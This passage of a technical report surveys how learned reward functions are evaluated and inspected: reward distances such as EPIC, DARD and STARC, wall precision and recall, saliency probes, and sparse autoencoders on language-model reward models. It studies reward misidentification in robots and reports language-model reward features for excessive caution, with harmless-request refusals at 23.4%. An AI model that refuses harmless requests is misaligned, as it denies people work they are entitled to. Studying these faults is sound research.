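Someone who built a simulator knows its true reward and the location of every wall, so they can compare an inferred reward or wall with the real one. Which comparison matters depends on the intended use, and a reward can pass a weak test but fail a stronger one. Lazzati and Metelli define the error separately for each use. For imitation, it is the difference in true reward between the learner and the expert. For planning under new dynamics, it is the true reward lost under those dynamics. For someone who wants the reward itself, it is a distance between rewards.

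### Held-out demonstrations and trained policies

The easiest test is to set some demonstrations aside, fit the reward to the rest, and compute how probable the fitted model makes the held-out ones. This test can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. On the small grid, it would take nearly 500 held-out detours to make a wall at (3,3) a hundred times as probable as a penalty of 6 for entering the square.

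False walls are easier to detect. Suppose the greedy search puts a false wall at (3,4) after seeing five trips below the obstacle. A single held-out trip over the top would have probability zero on that map, which would rule the map out. But if the expert always passes below, the held-out data will contain no such trip.

A stronger test trains a policy on the learned reward and measures its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. Regret should be judged against the largest possible regret for the task. Suppose an agent on the small grid chooses its route to G using the reward with the fictitious bonus for row 4. It has no regret while the obstacle is there, but a regret of 2 once the obstacle is removed. Every route to G earns between −6 and −4, so 2 is the most the agent could have lost.

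*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this test goes wrong. A correct reward fails if the training algorithm can't optimise it, and a wrong reward passes if its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, the agent correctly goes to A while A is open. If A closes, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

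### Why subtracting rewards misleads

Comparing the two rewards directly avoids training a policy, but simply subtracting one from the other gives misleading answers:

| Two rewards on the small grid | Difference per step | Best routes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step; −0.01 per step | 0.99 | the same |
| −0.01 per step; +0.01 per step | 0.02 | opposite |
| −1 per step; 0 towards G and −2 away from it | 1 | the same |

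An agent that gains 0.01 per step gets the most reward by walking for as long as possible, even though its reward is numerically very close to one that favours the shortest route. The third row is an example of potential shaping.

Researchers have therefore designed distances that remove shaping, rescale both rewards, and then measure the difference. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes these distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards.

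### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). To remove shaping, it replaces the reward for each move from s to s′ with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term then contains −γΦ(s′) and the third contains +Φ(s), which cancel those additions. The last term cancels the remaining constants.

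EPIC handles the other two steps together by computing the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores their units and any constant offset. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

We apply EPIC to the small grid by letting the agent stay at G without penalty once it arrives, drawing all 25 squares equally often, and setting γ to 1. The penalty of 1 per step then becomes +0.96 for entering G and −0.04 for entering any other square. The goal stands out, and every shaped version of the reward produces the same map. If we add the bonus of 1 for entering row 4, the distance from the true reward is 0.56. The distance therefore reveals a fault that doesn't show in the trained policy while the obstacle is in place.

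Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward's numbers. K is large if the moves used to compute the distance seldom include those the best policies make. With uniform sampling on the small grid, K could be as high as 2,500, so at γ = 0.9 the bound could be 400,000 times ‖R‖D. Regret must vanish as the distance does, but a distance of 0.1 guarantees almost nothing.

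Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in a maze where an agent has to go around a wall. They trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and averaged the returns over nine training runs.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
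| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that adversarial IRL produced while learning its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Anyone who tested only the original policies would have wrongly concluded that the rewards were good.

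The team designed Mirage to be a misleading reward. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, and a distance cannot detect errors in moves it doesn't sample. The distance between the two rewards therefore looked small until the sample also included expert moves, which carried the agent past the wall.

### DARD

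The averages in EPIC include impossible moves, such as a jump from S straight to G. A formula can assign a reward to such a jump, but a neural network trained on real moves gives it an arbitrary value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced these random jumps with moves from a model of the dynamics. In their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), the adjusted reward is

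R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. Only the last term can still involve impossible moves, and on the small grid these cover at most three squares. The correlation step stays the same.

The change made a large difference for learned rewards. In a task with bouncing balls, policies trained on a reward network learned from labels did as well as those trained on the shaped true reward. EPIC put this network at a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward, while DARD put it at 0.03. In a robot arm task, EPIC ranked a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.17 and 0.18), although policies trained on the preference-based reward earned 33 and those trained on the label-based reward earned 82. DARD ranked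 the two correctly, but its distances of 0.06 and 0.05 barely reflected how much worse the preference-based reward was.

Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring moves all have similar rewards. The small grid is an extreme case, because the adjusted step penalty is zero except for moves that start next to G. Small errors elsewhere in a learned reward could therefore outweigh the nonzero values.

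### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees, called Standardised Reward Comparison. Each is computed in three steps:

1. Remove shaping, and average the reward over the possible outcomes of each action. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π, such as moving at random, and compute E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)], where V is the value of each state under π. The result measures how much better an action is than what π does on average.
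2. Divide the result by its overall size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as the root of the summed squared differences.

The averaging in step 1 removes a difference that EPIC and DARD leave in place. Suppose the floor is slippery and "right" from (2,3) leads to (3,3) or (2,4) with equal probability. Rewards of −2 and 0 for the two outcomes give every policy the same expected total as a reward of −1 for both. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

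Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the true reward. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under the learned reward. Its loss is limited by

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. A matching lower bound, with another constant, says that some switch of this kind loses at least a proportional amount. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. The worst case covers every switch the learned reward would approve, including ones that no real training algorithm would make. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly strong definition of regret.

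They prove that EPIC has neither bound. Its guarantee depends on the size of the true reward's numbers. Shaping can inflate these without limit, even though the gap between the best and worst routes to G on the small grid would remain 2. They also show that two rewards can rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD has no proven regret bound, and impossible moves can still affect it. In one example, the agent goes around a loop of three states whatever it does, and the two rewards differ only on impossible moves. The DARD distance between them is still positive, although no policy is better than any other.

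To measure the practical advantage, the team compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed the regret of policies optimised for the wrong reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, squared differences | 0.856 |
| STARC, absolute differences | 0.873 |

The improvement is moderate. A correlation of 0.856 accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC, so a distance is better for screening rewards than for confirming that one is right. The choice of scaling and final measure also matters, and a different choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's method of removing shaping to 0.052. In a continuous robot arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is zero. A reversed reward scored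 1.71, so the ranking was still sensible, but the estimates can't be read as absolute errors.

STARC distances also depend on the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because an evaluator only needs to sample moves and can use the environment where the agent will work. Still, a distance computed with the wall in one place has to be recomputed when the wall moves. EPIC gives one distance for all dynamics, but it also scores impossible moves.

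### Newer comparisons

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating state values for STARC can take as much computation as training a policy, a step these distances were meant to avoid. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for needing rewards for most pairs of states. The small grid has 625 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent can make only 80 moves. In an eight-state example where EPIC's adjusted reward should always be the same, its standard deviation rose from 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing to 7.4 with 77% missing.

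Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages over observed moves so that shaping cancels more reliably. On 20-by-20 grids where agents could move only to neighbouring squares, SRRD recognised shaped copies of a reward much better than DARD or EPIC. EPIC was hardly better than not removing shaping at all. A second test used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. These tests measure how well a distance recognises similar rewards, which is less directly useful than predicting regret, and they didn't include STARC.

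Another option is to compare how two rewards rank complete routes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for checking a reward against a person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs of routes that both rankings put in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ count the pairs that are tied in only one ranking. One example compares four routes on the grid without the obstacle: straight across, along row 4, along row 2, and one with a step back in row 3. The true reward ranks the straight route first and ties the other three. The reward with a bonus for row 4 ranks the row 4 route first and the straight route second, and ties the other two. So P = 2, Q = 1 and two pairs are tied only in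 the true ranking. The score is 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this score because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. The choice of routes affects the score, since the two rewards would agree perfectly without the row 4 route. The routes should also share a start and an end, because shaping can otherwise change how they rank.

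### Precision and recall for walls and goals

An evaluator who knows the real walls can score an inferred map directly:

- Precision is the share of inferred walls that are real.
- Recall is the share of real walls that the method inferred.

The small grid has one real wall, at (3,3). The table shows how many steps an agent plans for three trips when it relies on different maps.

| Inferred walls | Precision | Recall | (1,3) to (5,3) | (1,4) to (5,4) | (2,1) to (2,5) |
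|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| (3,3), (3,4) | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (2,3), (4,3), (3,2) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| None | undefined | 0 | 4, through the wall | 4 | 4 |

The false wall at (3,4) doesn't lengthen the trip from the original start, because the agent can pass below the obstacle. On the trip from (1,4) to (5,4), it makes the agent take six steps instead of four. The third map, which the greedy search inferred from a single detour, has no regret on the first two trips, although none of its walls is real.

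The same thing happens in published tests. On 7-by-7 grids, Liu and colleagues found that most algorithms learned policies close to the expert's, but the inferred constraints differed significantly from the real ones and usually covered too much of the map. Missing some real constraints may be unavoidable. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the overlap between inferred and true constraints stayed below 1 on two of four grids, because the method searches for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior. Recall is therefore worth reporting twice, once for all walls and once for those that a sensible route would otherwise have crossed.

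If a method gives each wall a probability, precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. Glazier and colleagues count a false positive when the estimated probability exceeds the true one by more than a margin, and they highlight the margin that minimises false positives. A strict enough cut-off always avoids false positives because no wall passes it, so precision and recall should be reported together.

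Goals are simpler to score. The evaluator can record the probability assigned to the true goal and the number of steps between the true goal and the most probable one.

### A test protocol

The strongest test is to see how the agent behaves in a changed environment, where errors that made no difference before can lead to worse behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned rewards on a constrained 36-square grid, then removed the constraints. One of the methods that accounted for the constraints during learning clearly did better than the rest. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead made the agent's moves increasingly random, which slightly lowered its reward and slightly increased its constraint violations.

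A changed environment can still miss an error that it doesn't touch, so a protocol should include several changes as well as the cheaper tests:

1. Train the same optimiser on the true reward and walls, and again with the walls left out. The first run shows what a perfect inference would achieve, and the second shows whether the walls affect behaviour at all.
2. Give the distance a known answer. A shaped copy of the true reward should score about zero, and a reversed one should score near the maximum.
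3. Run the inference, then measure held-out likelihood, regret, distance, precision and recall in the original environment. Compute distances on a mixture of random and expert moves.
4. Change the start, goal, walls and dynamics one at a time, then together. Train a new policy each time, and measure regret and violations.
5. Repeat everything with new demonstrations and new random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.

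The control in step 1 matters because the optimiser can fail even when the reward is correct. In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing balls task, policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 and those trained on a learned one 12.0. Without the control, 9.6 might look like the effect of a bad reward. Liu and colleagues used both controls to choose the limits in their highway benchmark. They rejected a speed limit of 35 m/s because cars in many of the recordings started above it, so even an agent given the limit would break it.

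Step 5 can reveal uncertainty about the reward even when the fit is good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted rewards to the decisions of 52 people. Its main method, SC-AIRL, fitted about equally well with each of three seeds, but the rewards from two of the seeds had a correlation of only 0.80. SC-AIRL's reward had almost as high a correlation, 0.76 to 0.78, with the reward from a method that fitted far worse. Some of the disagreement may be harmless shaping, which a plain correlation doesn't necessarily remove.

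### Tracing a failure to its cause

The pattern of results indicates where to look first:

| Result | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on the true reward also do badly | optimiser | train longer, or solve a small version exactly |
| The model fits even the training demonstrations poorly | features or expert model | give every state its own weight; if the fit stays poor, suspect the expert model |
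| Training demonstrations fit well, held-out ones poorly | too little data | add demonstrations of the same kind |
| Regret is low in the original environment and high after a change | demonstrations too alike, or features that can't express the task | add demonstrations from new starts; if the error remains, add features |
| Inference works for simulated experts and fails for people | expert model | simulate experts with other kinds of error |
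| Results vary between policies trained on one fixed reward | optimiser | compare with the variation under the true reward |
| Rewards fitted to the same data disagree after removing shaping | data that don't determine the reward, or unstable training | compare how well each reward fits |

Recording reward error and regret separately helps explain why a learned reward performs poorly in a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the error of the learned reward in the original environment and the regret in the new one. If the error is small where the expert went but the regret is large, the new environment probably depends on rewards that the demonstrations didn't cover, or the optimiser has failed there. The paper's reward error is a squared difference, so it is meaningful only if the method also resolves the ambiguity from reward shaping.

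## Inspecting a learned reward network

The distances in the previous section require the true reward for comparison, but people usually learn a reward because they can't write the true one down. Michaud and colleagues therefore examine the learned reward itself, ideally before anyone trains a policy on it. They expect this to be easier than examining a policy, because a reward is often simpler.

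Researchers inspect a reward network by changing its input and recording the effect on its output, because reading its individual weights reveals very little.

### Three ways to probe a network

Suppose a network takes two pictures of the small grid, from before and after a step, and outputs the reward for that step.

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, here each pixel. Drawn as a map, it is brightest where a small change would affect the reward most. It is quick to compute, but it describes only the effect of small changes to one image. If the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature the network depends on heavily.

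An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when the user blurs each region of the image in turn. It suits large images, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much. Blurring removes information about where things are or, if the input includes several frames, how they are moving. However, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of saliency maps for game-playing agents, warns that altering pixels can produce images for which the network's output may not be well-defined.

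A counterfactual input is an input the user makes by hand to test a hypothesis. Suppose the saliency map highlights (3,3) when the agent steps onto the obstacle there. The network may have learned to give low reward to obstacles, or only to the middle of the grid. To find out which, the user can move the obstacle to (3,4). If the low reward moves with it, the network responds to the obstacle, but if the low reward stays at (3,3), the network has memorised a location.

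Counterfactual inputs take time to design, so Michaud and colleagues use saliency and occlusion maps to suggest hypotheses before testing them with counterfactuals. They also tried four other ways of attributing the output to parts of the input, including Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

### CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals

The first test used CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld that the network receives as 11-by-11 greyscale images. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise.

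The network's predictions closely matched the true reward, as they would if it detected the agent's arrival at the goal block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so detecting its arrival requires comparing the block's position in the picture from before the step with the agent's position in the picture from after it. The saliency maps showed that the predicted reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

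They tested this with three hand-made inputs. The table lists them with the ordinary cases, including those from TwoGoals, a second environment that has a goal block in both corners.

| Situation after the step | Goal blocks visible | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlipGoal, agent on the goal | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Test 1: goal deleted from the picture | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
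| CoinFlipGoal, agent elsewhere | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Test 2: second goal added, agent on one of them | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| TwoGoals, agent elsewhere | 2 | 0 | slightly negative |
| Test 3: many goals added, agent on one of them | many | 1 | large and negative |

The reward network's output depends on how many blocks are visible, regardless of whether the agent has reached one. In CoinFlipGoal this makes no difference, because the block disappears exactly when the agent arrives.

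The network's outputs in TwoGoals were also wrong, but policies trained on them earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because arriving at a goal still hides one block, which raises the output from slightly negative to about zero (see the table), so the agent gains by going there. The learned reward works much like the penalty per step in the small grid.

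A different change would make the learned reward fail completely. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to this object and earn nothing under the true reward.

### The ball and the score display

They then trained reward networks on two Atari games, with the four latest frames as input, and used occlusion maps to see which parts of the screen affected the learned reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the reward depended mainly on the area around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mainly on the score display.

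The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step in which the player earns a point, so the network can predict the reward from any change in those pixels, without having to recognise the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, so the network can't use the display in this way.

As expected from the maps, removing the display left the Breakout network's output unchanged but made the Seaquest network's output much noisier. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the display, using either the true reward or the network's output. The returns below are measured in true reward.

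| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on network | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score display lowered the performance of agents trained on the learned reward from 712 to 540, but it hurt the control agents, which were trained on the true reward, even more. The drop is therefore not clear evidence of damage from the missing score. The network could still train a fairly good policy without the feature that its output depended on most. The results don't show that removing the display helped, because they include no measure of variation between training runs.

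Michaud and colleagues trained all of these networks directly on the true reward, using transitions from an expert's games. This is much easier than inferring rewards from demonstrations, as IRL does, because the network is given the correct reward for every transition. The network in CoinFlipGoal still learned the wrong rule, because the expert's runs never included a case where the block was missing and the agent hadn't reached it. An IRL algorithm would have the same gap in its data and would also have to infer the rewards.

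### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Saliency and occlusion maps treat every change in output as important, including changes from potential shaping, which can't affect the best policy. Jenner and Gleave remove these first. They search the shaped versions of a learned reward for the simplest one, r′, and plot that instead. They measure simplicity in two ways:

- Sparsity: the average of |r′|, or of log(1 + |r′|), over all transitions. Minimising this pushes most rewards towards zero.
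- Smoothness: the average change in r′ from one step to the next, again with or without the logarithm.

The search uses gradient descent and only needs to be able to evaluate the original reward, so it works however that reward was learned.

In a 10-by-10 grid, the true reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised it with three kinds of shaping: the distance to the goal, the same distance with its sign reversed, and random numbers. In each case, both measures recovered a map close to the original, with the goal square clearly visible. The measures also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal.

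These true rewards were simple in ways that the measures favour, but other true rewards may not be. The small grid's reward of −1 per step isn't sparse, and shaping can turn it into 0 for steps towards any chosen square and −2 for steps away from it. The average of |r′| over all 80 possible moves is 1 for each of these versions. The logarithmic measure is 0.69 for the uniform reward and 0.55 for the others, so minimising it would select a reward that leads to a particular square, but that square could just as easily be the top left corner as G. Minimising the smoothness measure would correctly select the uniform reward. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing the user the results of several measures because a reward can be easy to understand in more than one way.

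The method worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences (judgments about which of two trajectories is better) remained very noisy, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. Rewards from adversarial IRL differed even more from the true reward, and their simplified maps were still unreadable. Since the method could remove shaping from the artificial examples, Jenner and Gleave infer that the learned rewards differ from the true reward by more than shaping. Adversarial IRL's large EPIC distances in the maze experiment support this inference, because EPIC ignores shaping. The maps are probably unreadable partly because they show every transition, including many that the demonstrations never covered.

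They used the same reasoning in mountain car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Simplifying the rewards learned from preferences made them clearer, but they were still noisy. When they shaped the true reward in simple ways and then simplified it, the noise did not appear, so the noise in the learned rewards is probably real error.

A simplified plot also doesn't show what a training algorithm will do. Shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from what the plot suggests.

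### Comparing alternative routes

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* applies counterfactual tests to a reward that adversarial IRL learned from 1,000 demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building in a gridworld. For each recorded trajectory, an algorithm picks a starting point, searches for a different continuation, and shows the user both continuations with their average rewards. The search favours pairs that are similar but receive very different rewards, and it also applies four other criteria. Each alternative is something the agent could actually do, unlike a hand-drawn picture.

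The evaluation used a second neural network instead of people. This network learned from 800 of these pairs, described by 46 hand-made features, and then predicted the rewards of new ones. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. Training on pairs from the best search algorithm gave much better predictions than training on random pairs, but still left much of the learned reward unexplained. The paper gives several possible reasons, including that the learned reward often assigned different values to apparently similar situations.

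Shaping may have contributed too, because it doesn't cancel when the two continuations end in different states.

### Sensitivity and behaviour

A feature that strongly affects the reward may not affect behaviour, and one that barely affects the reward may determine it. Suppose a learned reward for the small grid, without the obstacle, has three parts:

- −1 for every step
- +10 for every step right and −10 for every step left
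- +0.5 for every square entered in row 4

The second part is by far the largest, so a sensitivity map would highlight the column the agent is in. But it adds exactly 40 to every route from S to G. The bonus for row 4 is only a twentieth of that size per step, but it determines which route is best:

| Reward used | Straight route | Along row 4 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 36 | 36.5 | along row 4 |
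| Without the ±10 | −4 | −3.5 | along row 4 |
| Without the bonus for row 4 | 36 | 34 | straight |

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues found trained networks in which a weak feature had a large effect. They learned rewards for three simulated robot tasks from about 52,000 comparisons between trajectories. The rewards predicted held-out comparisons well, but policies trained on them mostly failed.

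| Task | Held-out comparisons correct | Success with true reward | Success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 97% | 1% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the optimiser did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The saliency map showed only a slight positive gradient for joint speed, which came from a weak correlation in the training data. But spinning increased the speed far beyond its usual range, so the small gradient produced a large reward. The map also showed that the network rewarded an increase in one component of the distance to the target, when it should have rewarded a decrease.

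In the feeding task, the network should have rewarded reducing the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it rewarded reducing the signed difference between their positions. Almost all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two quantities agree. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Checking only that the reward depended on the spoon's position relative to the mouth would not have revealed the error.

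A network can learn the wrong reward and still produce good behaviour. The CoinFlipGoal network produced good policies in two environments, even though it had learned to count visible blocks. To detect a case like this, the user has to find a change that makes the learned rule and the intended rule give different rewards.

### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Most work on this subject in 2025 and 2026 concerns reward models for language models. A reward model of this kind is a network that scores a response to a prompt, and it is usually trained on people's choices between two responses. With newer tools, researchers can examine the network's internal activations and form more specific hypotheses than they could from a saliency map.

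The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations h as a combination of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, w·h + b. If h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + c, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and c is a constant, then

reward ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

so each feature makes a separate contribution to the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the encoder into the reward model, so that changing a feature's weight changes the score directly.

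Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closest to IRL as this report has described it. They treat a language model that was trained on human feedback as the expert, and infer the reward that would explain how it differs from the model before that training. Their formula is the maximum entropy one, adjusted for what the earlier model already tended to write:

P_after(response) ∝ P_before(response) × exp(reward / β)

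The reward network is trained to score one response from the later model above four from the earlier model. This avoids summing over all possible responses.

In a test on five models with known rewards, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. When new models were trained on the recovered rewards, an outside judge preferred their responses to the original models' responses 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

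Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the recovered reward into features. They collected examples of known faults, such as needlessly long answers, and flagged the features that contributed unusually heavily to the reward on these examples. They found 22 features for long answers and 19 for excessive caution, such as stock refusals. GPT-4o labelled the first group as verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. The labels partly reflect the team's choice of examples, because they gave GPT-4o only text from the faulty ones.

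Removing the flagged features and training again gives better evidence. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 90.8%. The features as a group therefore affected behaviour, although this doesn't confirm that each label is correct. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it can't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

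Other studies establish only an association. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by how differently they activate on preferred and rejected responses, and uses GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety. In a check of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same score more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that people can interpret the features, but not that the features cause the reward.

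Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured that gap in two widely used reward models. For each of 64 components, he compared its direct contribution to the score with its causal effect, measured by replacing its activity on the better response with its activity on the worse one. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, whereas it would be close to 1 if direct contribution predicted causal effect. In one example, the last layers contributed most to the score directly, but replacing the activity of the first layers had by far the largest effect. Nadaf used only one pair of responses for each of six comparisons, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

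Studies of sparse autoencoders in general give similar warnings. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a feature with a stronger association need not have a larger effect when changed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones on a test of whether small groups of features could identify concepts. A feature that appears to represent a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses that concept.

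Plausible verbal explanations also often fail when tested. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. It then tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it named to the worse response, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the better one, which should lower the score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. A smaller model trained on the results of such tests reached 48% at best.

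Counterfactuals can also test how a reward model responds to changes that should make no difference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that reward models can reverse their preference between two answers after a rewording that keeps the meaning, or after someone adds a generic warning to the better answer.

The recent work therefore supports the conclusion Michaud and colleagues reached in 2020. Looking at what a network responds to can suggest an explanation, but confirming it requires changing the feature and, if the question is about behaviour, training a new policy.

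### An inspection procedure

Michaud and colleagues warn that their tools can reveal problems but can't rule them out, so a reward that passes the following steps may still be wrong.

1. Before looking at any maps, write down what the reward should depend on. Also list things that merely accompany success, such as a score display.
2. Simplify the reward using several measures and plot the results. Do the same with a shaped copy of a simple, known reward. If only the learned reward stays noisy, the noise is probably not shaping.
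3. Make saliency or occlusion maps for many transitions, including failures and places the expert seldom visited. Check the sign of each gradient as well as its size, and consider how far an agent could push the feature.
4. For each pattern, write down at least two rules that would produce it, and make inputs on which the rules disagree. For a suspected wall, move the wall and leave everything else in place.
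5. Train a policy and watch what it does. If it behaves badly and the learned reward scores it above good behaviour, the reward is at fault.
6. Remove the suspect feature from the environment or the reward, and train again. If the true reward is available, train a control on it with the same change to the environment.
7. Repeat the inspection on a network trained with a different random seed, to see whether it learns the same rule.

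## Building the reward from readable parts

A user can restrict the reward to a readable form from the start, rather than explain an opaque network after training. The parts of a readable reward may still fail to match the task or to drive behaviour.

Most of the methods below learn from demonstrations. The exceptions are decision trees and concept bottlenecks, which learn from preference comparisons.

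### One reward in three forms

Suppose each step on the small grid costs 1, and entering the obstacle at (3,3) costs another 10. Here is that reward as a weighted sum, a decision tree and a program:

```
Weighted features
  R = -1 × (step taken) - 10 × (enters (3,3))

Decision tree, applied to the square entered
  column ≥ 3?
    no:  -1
    yes: column ≥ 4?
      yes: -1
      no:  row ≥ 3?
        no:  -1
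        yes: row ≥ 4?
          yes: -1
          no:  -11

Program
  def reward(column, row):
      if column == 3 and row == 3:
          return -11
      return -1
```

All three rewards give the same number for every step, so they favour the same behaviour. The weighted sum is the shortest, but somebody had to supply "enters (3,3)" as a feature. The tree takes only the column and row as inputs, but it needs four tests to isolate one square because each test compares one number with a threshold. The program can combine conditions freely, but gradient-based methods can't find it.

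### Building features from simpler ones

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that automatically builds features such as "column 3 and row 3". FIRL starts with simple components and no features. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the algorithm repeatedly updates its reward and builds a small regression tree over the states. Each path through the tree is a logical conjunction of components, which becomes a new feature.

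FIRL was tested on a simulated highway, where the "lawful" driver avoided speeding in the right lane. Expressing that rule requires the conjunction of speed and lane. The table shows the driving each method produced on a new stretch of road.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature counts | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
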